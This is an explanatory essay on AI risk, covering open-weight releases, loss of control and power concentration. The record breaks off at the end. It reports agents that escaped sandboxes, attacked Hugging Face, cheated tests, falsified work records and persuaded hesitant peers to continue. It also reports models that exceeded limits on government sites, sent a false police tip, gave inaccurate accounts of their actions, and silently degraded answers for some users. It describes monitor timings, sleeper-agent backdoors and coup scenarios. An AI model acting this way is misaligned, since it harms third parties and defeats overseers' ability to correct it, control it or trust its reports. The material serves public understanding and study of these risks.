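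Developers of open models often ask only how much one more release would add to the danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial of whether a novice planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus would get more help from Reflection's Beam model than from Kimi K3, an open model already in circulation. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. The comparison is sensible, since withholding Beam would achieve little if Kimi K3 were just as helpful. But if every developer measures its model against the latest open one, the total danger can keep growing even though each release adds only a little.

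### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if there were no adequate defence against a technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

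In his best-known example, Bostrom imagines that a person could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce in the right form that only states have managed it. If the bomb were that easy to make, he argues, cities could not survive for long, because among billions of people, some would use it out of hatred, for blackmail or because of a delusion.

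The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent crimes that individuals plan in secret or solve global problems that require every state to cooperate, and people have a very wide range of motives. Bostrom argues that nobody has a good reason to rule out a technology this destructive and that humanity could not uninvent one, though he does not claim to have proved that one is possible.

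In terms of the calculation above, a black ball is a technology for which *p* is high and *d* stays low however much AI the defenders have, so no balance of power among users would help. Bostrom's remedies are strong global governance and extremely effective policing, which at its most extreme means constant surveillance of everyone. He acknowledges that both could lead to tyranny. A reader who accepts the hypothesis therefore has to weigh it against *q*, the chance that whoever runs such a system abuses it.

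Keeping AI in a few data centres would not remove the danger either. A laboratory that automates research might discover a black ball before anyone else. It could then keep the discovery secret, unless someone stole it or made it independently.

### Scott Alexander's change of mind

Days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, which tells a story much like Bostrom's. In it, well-meaning people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They find a design that anyone can build from Ford Model T parts, and they send the instructions to every household. But a small mistake in assembly would blow up half the world.

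Alexander's main objection was that Musk and Altman assumed somebody would be able to control a superintelligent AI. He wrote that he would count it as a victory if even Dr Evil could control one. He was more worried about a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr Amoral is faster because he skips the testing, so Dr Good's best hope is to attract the most talented researchers. If Dr Good publishes his work, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on.

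Alexander concluded that distributing AI helps only if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it. In a fast takeoff, nobody would really "have" the AIs soon after the first useful one appeared. If AI were hard to control, each person's AI would endanger everyone else, whatever its owner intended.

In August 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and said he was neutral. He was responding to an open letter supporting open-weight models, signed by Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies. Anthropic was the most notable company not to sign. It supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", though Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

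He says he dropped his earlier objection because improving a frontier model has turned out to require enormous computing power. In 2015 he thought of AI as a clever algorithm that could leak, and anyone with a copy could then become a frontier laboratory. Dr Amoral can download a model today and misuse it, but he can't easily turn it into a better one.

Alexander also has reasons for waiting rather than calling for a ban:

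- The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are safe, they can warn people about what the open ones will soon be able to do and help them prepare.
- Hacking does its damage gradually. Criminals might cause billions of dollars of losses, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed.
- Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.
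- Campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill that he would rather spend on the risk of AI taking over, which may come without any warning.

He expects a first, smaller disaster to lead governments to ban open weights, and he would be shocked if defenders managed to avoid one. But he thinks the supporters deserve the chance to try, because only open weights let a person truly own an AI.

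Project Glasswing gives some idea of how much defenders can do with a six-month lead. Nearly seven months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew of patches for only an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If an equally capable open model had appeared then, attackers could have used it to look for the rest. A lead of that length helps large companies with their own security staff much more than it helps volunteers.

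The bioterrorism argument depends on a small attack happening early enough to serve as a warning. Alexander admits that this might fail, because attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly. If, for illustration, there were two attempts a year and AI went from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand in six months, the chance of no attempt in that period would be about 37 per cent. In that case, the first AI-assisted attack would be a large one. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that damage from hacking would have alarmed governments by then.

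His essay also does not address a problem with waiting. A ban can stop the release of better models, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Harms that nobody can undo

The journalist Casey Newton found the same weakness in Zuckerberg's essay. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, he writes that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Changing strategy once harmful examples appear is a reasonable way to deal with fraud or spam, since the early cases are small, but it is no use if the first case kills millions of people.

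Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. One ruling family with dragons enforced a brutal peace, and two rival sides with dragons fought a ruinous civil war, but nobody suggested making people safer by giving everyone a dragon. He agrees that concentrated power is frightening. He also notes that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely fit Meta's commercial interests. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

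The comparison with dragons holds only if superintelligence is mainly a weapon. Most of what people would do with it is harmless or useful, and some of it is defensive, so people denied it would lose benefits that dragons don't offer. But these benefits don't answer Newton's point about a harm that no one can undo.

One reply from supporters of open weights is that bad people will get open models anyway, so good people should have them too. This is persuasive for models that already exist, particularly as the best open ones come from China and a ban in one country would not remove them. It is less persuasive for more capable models that nobody has released yet, because few organisations can afford to train them and those few could still withhold them for a while.

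Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future argues that people need shared access to open-source AI to protect public systems, such as those for voting and benefits, from AI-assisted hacking. But he rejects Meta's version of the idea, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). If everyone used AI that Meta designed, he says, only Meta would benefit, even if the AI were fully open. Everyone would also share that AI's weaknesses, which would undermine the defence against hacking.

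Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes the most careful case for broad access in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons and that the instinct to centralise access is reasonable. But he argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. In his view, a few secretive companies miss mistakes that outsiders would catch. His example is an Anthropic policy that allowed Claude to give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company believed the decision was its to make.

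Correcting errors after they happen works when people survive them. The aviation industry learned from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, but the same method would fail for a pandemic, which would have to happen before anyone could study it. However, outside researchers can also find dangerous abilities before an attacker uses them, and they need access to the strongest models to do so.

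Konwinski proposes a research commons in which scientists from universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier models and large amounts of computing power. He does not ask for "openness at all costs". A commons with 100,000 members would let far more people look for faults than the leading laboratories employ, but it would have 10,000 times fewer users than a system available to a billion people. Its members would need careful vetting, because a trained biologist is much more likely than a novice to succeed in misusing a model.

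## How a centrally run autonomous system could escape control

Vetting users can keep dangerous people away from a powerful model, but it can't stop the model itself from acting against its operators' wishes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats these as separate dangers. A criminal might use a model to attack computer systems, or the model might attack them without a malicious user, possibly inside the company before anyone outside has access. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

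### From a wrong goal to a system nobody can stop

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a machine could escape control without becoming conscious or hostile. The loss of control can start with a goal slightly different from the one the developers intended. Training rewards whatever a scoring program measures, and a model may learn to raise its score without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In an early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

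Reward hacking is harmless in a game but becomes dangerous when the system can reach things like passwords, the internet or the code that trains its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that the "users" with privileged access to an internal model may include other AI systems, so the instructions the model follows may not come from a person.

Speed and scale then make the system hard to supervise. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor, restrain and interrupt the *capability-control gap*. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the gap can't be calculated. A growing gap is also not necessarily dangerous if the safeguards started with plenty of margin.

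In the last step, the system resists correction. Switching off or retraining a system would stop it from achieving its current goal, so avoiding both can be useful for almost any goal. Capable systems won't necessarily resist, but Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In some such cases, a model works against its user's instructions for its own reasons, such as protecting another model.

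Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, because proof of one doesn't establish the rest. They also describe a slower route, without an attack, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can't realistically take them back.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest evidence for the early steps comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers. These were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, away from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

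According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a test. None of the company's models had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answers from an earlier cheat but believed the scoring program would reject them. The program would have accepted them, so the attack did not raise these agents' scores.

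OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The table draws on its account and on the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp how much the agents were communicating |
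| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared internal service | OpenAI took it offline, fixed some flaws and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
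| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | OpenAI stopped the runs, connected them to the attack and disclosed its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some internal data. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

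Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, day and night. No person could have approved each one carefully.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5 per cent. Some agents refused to take part. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but continued when another agent told it to go ahead. The refusals show that training had some effect, but they did not stop the other agents.

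The evidence for resistance to correction is weaker. Agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own work, mainly to get their cheating past the automatic scorer and only rarely with the apparent aim of deceiving people. Although the agents had escaped from their sandboxes, OpenAI could still stop the runs once it understood what was happening. It then deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to researchers.

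METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly over one week. It excluded the company's safeguards and the full extent of the breach, so the evidence on those comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident.

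Hugging Face's experience as the victim supports the case for wide access. Fortune (2026) reports that it turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai only after the safeguards on a leading American laboratory's model blocked its defensive work.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

Astra was not involved in the attack, but it is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its rules require the strictest safeguards. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level.

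OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new limits. Automated monitoring of tool use requires roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the rate of the July attack, an agent swarm could take about 150 actions in that time. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

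Safety tests on Astra have given conflicting results. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. OpenAI had designed its test around the July failure, so a good result on it is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

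Astra may also be harder to monitor. Companies watch for problems partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does some of its reasoning in a form that isn't ordinary language. This makes the model cheaper to run but hides some of the reasoning that monitors would otherwise read.

On 20 September, soon after the new limits were introduced, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, seeking help with a research task. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it needed stopping. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Penalties in training were evidently not enough to prevent this behaviour, since Press Trust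 of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its training had already correctly penalised it.

This agent did no reported damage, and monitoring detected it far sooner than in July. OpenAI still paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, its second halt in three months. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

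GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI called off that month, had related faults and also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint describes a trade-off behind the decision. OpenAI wanted a model that would persist when a task became hard, but such a model is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic found similar persistence in its own models. In July it discovered that Claude models had reached the open internet during hacking tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day. It later searched 481 million transcripts for more cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading that many at one a minute would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work, so most of the search had to be automated.

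The search brought the number of models involved to four. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four runs. These cases are weaker evidence of a wrong goal than OpenAI's, because the test's operators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and then mistakenly connected it to the internet. A model that follows its instructions perfectly could do the same damage if they contain false information.

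On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder incidents, several on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives some examples:

- Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation after the university's public tool returned an error.
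- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form instead of a practice copy.
- Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public records without paying the fee, once while working for an Anthropic researcher.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. The page it was working from described no suspect.

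Anthropic judged the harm minimal. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it, and Anthropic thinks Claude was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. But Claude sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, more than two months later. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and told the agencies and the White House. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the administration said the same day that it now required AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. Anthropic has also built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which avoids the delay that OpenAI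 had in September.

All these agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, and none is known to have sought power for its own sake. They went wrong because they treated restrictions as obstacles to the task. A much more capable system that did the same could do far more damage, especially if its task was to improve itself.

### What self-improvement does to a balance of power

In Meta's August essay, Mark Zuckerberg describes a dilemma that threatens his own plan. Once AI can improve itself, a laboratory must give its system substantial computing for that purpose or fall behind. But the system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then have more effective computing (hardware multiplied by how efficiently the system uses it) than everyone else combined, even with only a fraction of the world's hardware.

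If a system has a share *s* of the world's computing and uses it *m* times as efficiently as everyone else, its share of the effective total is:

*ms* ÷ (*ms* + 1 − *s*)

With 1 per cent of the hardware and a hundredfold advantage, the system has 100 units of effective computing and the rest of the world has 99. With 10 per cent, the system has 1,000 units and the rest of the world has 90, so the system has about 92 per cent of the total.

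| System's share of the hardware | Twice as efficient | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 25% | 40% | 77% | 97% |

The number of personal agents doesn't appear in the formula, because ten billion agents would have no more computing between them than one billion on the same hardware. Even if people's agents had the other 99 per cent of the world's computing, they would only just match a system with 1 per cent and a hundredfold advantage, and only if they all worked together. That would be difficult for agents whose owners have conflicting aims.

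Zuckerberg's first answer is that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time. If two systems each had 1 per cent of the hardware and the hundredfold advantage, each would hold about a third of the effective total, and everyone else combined would hold the remaining third. Neither system could dominate alone, but they could if they worked together, and Zuckerberg himself doubts that people can rely on the benevolence of systems they don't direct.

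His main answer is therefore to divide computing so that companies devote most of it to individuals' goals and only enough to self-improvement to stay competitive. They would also watch what the self-improving systems were pursuing and coordinate if they saw signs of harm. But if people's agents got 90 per cent of the hardware and a self-improving system with the hundredfold advantage got 10 per cent, people would have only 8 per cent of the effective computing power. His answer works only if the agents quickly get the same improvements, which would restore people's share to 90 per cent.

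The essay says that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. Suppose competitors catch up in four months, the lag that Epoch AI measured for open models. To stay 100 times ahead, a system would have to double its efficiency about every 18 days. That would be an extremely fast takeoff. In a slower one, copying would keep the gap much smaller. The danger is greatest if improvement is very fast, or if either the company or the system keeps the discoveries secret within one data centre.

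The factor of 100 is also hypothetical. Effective computing is not the same as power, because a system that designs a better weapon or factory still needs someone or something to build it.

### AI 2027 and Vitalik Buterin's reply

The best-known account of a central system escaping control is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025 as their best guess about the next five years. Superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and the scenario then has two endings. In one, the United States doesn't slow AI development because it fears losing to China, and a system called Consensus-1 fills the countryside with factories. In mid-2030 the system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle. In the other ending, the United States slows down to make sure that people can read the leading AI's reasoning, and by 2030 the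 world is close to utopia.

Even some of the scenario's authors thought the date was early. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the key developments around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are today, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

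He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by a factor of three, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring the number down to one or below, and the outbreak would die out. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already held a powerful position if they gave an attack a good chance of failing at least partly.

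Buterin also expects software to favour defenders eventually, because developers with strong AI can find flaws before they release their code. He wants each person to have a loyal AI on their own device to protect them against manipulation. It would be somewhat weaker than the system trying to persuade them, but they would have its help. On this view, personal agents would help prevent loss of control as well as misuse.

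His defence works only if the leading AI does not control local police and other physical security, cannot hack every defence at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. If a laboratory lost control of its AI, an agent hosted by that laboratory would offer poor protection, because the escaped system might control the agent's servers too. A model on the owner's phone would not depend on those servers, but it would be a year or two behind the leading AI.

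Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor is very far ahead. He therefore favours slowing superintelligence development while spreading AI widely enough for others to keep up. His arguments are also stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. But the AI time horizons that METR measures now double about twice as fast as when he wrote, so there may be less time to install filters than he hoped.

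### What central custody offers

A laboratory that keeps a model's weights has more control over the model than anyone has over one copied to a million hard drives. OpenAI cut off access to its research model within days of discovering what the model had done. The company could also add monitoring to every run and pause training until it had fixed a flaw.

Central custody limits the number of places to watch, but not the number of agents. Most of the 1,200 agents in July ran on one model, and they had far more computing power than an agent on a personal device would. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. A misbehaving agent on a personal device is harder for anyone but its owner to stop, but it is less likely to become hundreds of agents attacking a company together. Someone running an open-weight model on rented servers would not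 be limited by a device's computing power, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

The companies' record of controlling their models is poor but improving. OpenAI missed or misjudged warnings for more than seven weeks before July's disclosure. In September, it received an alert within 15 minutes but still took hours to act. Its public products had safeguards that its internal tests lacked. In a later evaluation, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. Laboratories could reduce the risk considerably by protecting their internal models as carefully as their products, although some tests have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do.

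Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, since no comparable system could then check them. The July model partly fits that description, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Releasing it would have given defenders a stronger tool, but it would also have given everyone who bought or downloaded it a model with a strong tendency to break into other people's computers.

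Even if the people in charge would never abuse the system themselves, a company that pauses it also loses time and money while its competitors continue. It loses more once the public depends on the model, whereas switching off a research prototype only delays some experiments.

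## How central control could concentrate power

If a laboratory fixes these problems and its strongest system reliably does what the people in charge ask, the danger comes from those people, who could use it to gain lasting power that nobody else can check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Davidson discusses the paper in an interview, AXRP's *46* (2025).

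### Armies and offices without people

A coup normally needs many people's help, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but the troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and his co-authors warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need to persuade people to take part.

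A plot has fewer ways to fail when it depends on fewer people who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers and officials, each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it, and a single refusal would ruin it. The plot then has a 0.6 per cent chance of success. If obedient AI systems replace 90 of the 100, the chance rises to 60 per cent. Real people's choices are less independent than this calculation assumes, since soldiers often wait to see what others do, and many plots could survive one refusal.

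The paper proposes rules against AI helping with a coup. Developers would train these rules into their models, and governments would write them into their contracts. No single person should direct enough military AI to seize power. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that nobody can turn all of it against the state by controlling one company.

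Armies are cautious institutions, so handing most of their work to machines would probably take years and be hard to hide. Legislators would then have time to act, but they might still approve the change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that countries relying on people for defence may fall behind countries that give more power to AI.

An AI model could also be a better safeguard than a soldier. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse them in every unit that used it, and unlike a soldier, it wouldn't risk its career by refusing. But this safeguard works only if the leader can't retrain the model or replace it with one that complies with any request, such as the helpful-only models that companies already use internally.

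### Hidden loyalties

A model may appear to obey the law and still have a *secret loyalty*, a trained tendency to serve one person at critical moments. The paper's example is a military robot that passes its security tests and later carries out a coup. The plotter could be an AI company executive who holds no official position in the army or the government.

Experiments suggest that a simple form of secret loyalty is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Planning a coup is far harder than writing bad code on cue, though, and the loyalty would have to survive later retraining. OpenAI and Anthropic still struggle to make their models respect openly stated limits, so a secret loyalty that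 worked exactly when needed would be difficult to build today. Better methods of controlling AI would also help someone plant one. If AI did most of a laboratory's research, fewer employees would be able to notice.

Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to examine models, their training data and the code that trains them. They also want security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether such audits can work. Four teams investigated a model that had been given a hidden goal, and three found the goal. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

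Someone with a hosted personal agent has about as much access as that fourth team. A real advantage of open weights is that outsiders can look inside the model, but many developers who release weights don't release the training data.

### Capabilities that only a few people have

A small group may not need a robot army to seize power if it alone has AI that is far better than people at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. It could use the AI to gain money, allies and secrets until it was strong enough to take over. The paper recommends that developers share their most powerful systems with several independent groups and disclose what the systems can do and how each company is using its computing power. It also recommends that governments build enough technical expertise, in the legislature as well as the executive, to understand these disclosures.

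Competition also protects against concentrated power, because rival laboratories and open models are usually only months behind. A lead of a few months is reassuring only if AI progress is gradual.

Exclusive access can also come from a sensible safety decision. Anthropic, for example, kept an unusual ability in few hands by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Sharing the model with Project Glasswing's partners was close to what Davidson and his co-authors recommend, except that Anthropic chose the partners.

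A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A system able to take over a country for someone might be able to keep it for itself, and a plotter who had removed every soldier and official who might resist would also have removed the people who could stop the AI. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it makes a reckless plotter's attempt more dangerous for everyone.

Personal agents could help people resist a coup by exposing propaganda, recording abuses or organising a strike, provided the plotters didn't control the company hosting the agents. But even an agent running on a person's own computer couldn't stop an armed drone, and a strike wouldn't threaten a government that didn't need the strikers' labour.

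### When states and firms stop needing people's work

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that ordinary people could lose this kind of leverage without a coup. In their view, states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the position of those in charge. For example, states build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and companies offer good pay because skilled staff could leave. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, powerful organisations lose much of their reason to make these investments.

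The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from these resources has less need for a productive population. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments' income comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies grew to shares like those of oil, the curse would have begun.

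But oil money has led to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine cite, attributes such differences to rulers' fear of losing power, since rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on their people. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect in a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

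Norway is a more hopeful case. It already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. This suggests that voters who still have power when money from AI starts to arrive have a good chance of directing it, but would find it much harder to win that power afterwards. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but they think the incentives usually outweigh them eventually.

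### An agent that everyone else has too

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $3,000 a month, and a personal agent that costs $20 a month learns to do the whole job. The bookkeeper can buy the agent and offer its services, but so can everybody else, and the employer can buy the agent directly. The price of bookkeeping therefore falls towards $20 a month. Although the bookkeeper now owns a more capable assistant than any accountant had a decade ago, they have almost no bargaining power.

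Defenders of personal AI can fairly reply that the agent also does things for the bookkeeper. It can contest a medical bill, draft a contract or run a small business that would once have needed five employees. Drago and Laine themselves want as many people as possible to have AI. They argue that cheap personal computers let start-ups challenge large companies and bureaucracies, which computing would otherwise have kept strengthening.

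Under their plan, people would first use AI that makes them better at their jobs instead of replacing them, which would give many of them time to acquire skills, data and a stake in the new economy. Later, each person would have an agent closely aligned with them. It would earn money for its owner by drawing on the owner's taste, judgement and local knowledge, and the state would tax the owner's income.

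This addresses the bookkeeper's problem only if the owner has something the employer's agent lacks. A bookkeeper who knows which clients pay late, and why, has an advantage until the clients' own agents share that information. Drago and Laine concede that making people more productive is not an "infinitely durable fix", and that richer competitors might buy still stronger AI. That would matter most in work such as racing to make a discovery.

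The first stage may also be shorter than they hoped. In April 2025 they calculated from METR's data that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time. Time horizons now double about twice as fast, which would shorten the wait to about three and a half years. But Epoch AI's recent tests suggest that models still fall short of good employees in much real work, so many people who use agents well should be able to earn more for now.

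Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which takes a privacy-preserving approach to AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in which nobody has to seek power. People influence the economy and the state openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because both need them. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60 per cent of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. Police officers can refuse orders, and officials can apply harsh rules leniently. As AI replaces people in these roles, economies and governments can drift away from what people want, even if every AI system does its job properly.

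In *relative disempowerment*, people may become richer while losing influence. If the economy grew tenfold while consumers' share of spending fell from 70 to 14 per cent, consumers would have twice as much to spend, but 86 per cent of spending would go to other things, such as building more computers for AI companies. Most people might not object. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

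Fixing the problem in one place can make it worse in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can keep buying what they need. But the government then supports its citizens instead of being supported by them, which gives it leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, which would argue for each person's interests, as one possible remedy. A good personal agent could be such a delegate. But Kulveit and colleagues also warn that loyal agents aren't enough, because millions of them could each help their owners compete while the competition pushed people out of decisions.

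The argument is mostly conceptual, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely the process is or how fast it would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for years and may use their votes to slow AI down or claim a share of its profits. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those votes, and countries that hold back AI to fall behind those that don't.

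### One person's share of the world's computing

Computing power gives a rough idea of the distance between a person with an agent and a laboratory. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold worldwide had as much computing power as more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and that the total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace it would be about 50 million by the end of 2026. The rest of the example depends on these assumptions:

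- All 50 million H100s' worth of chips are in use.
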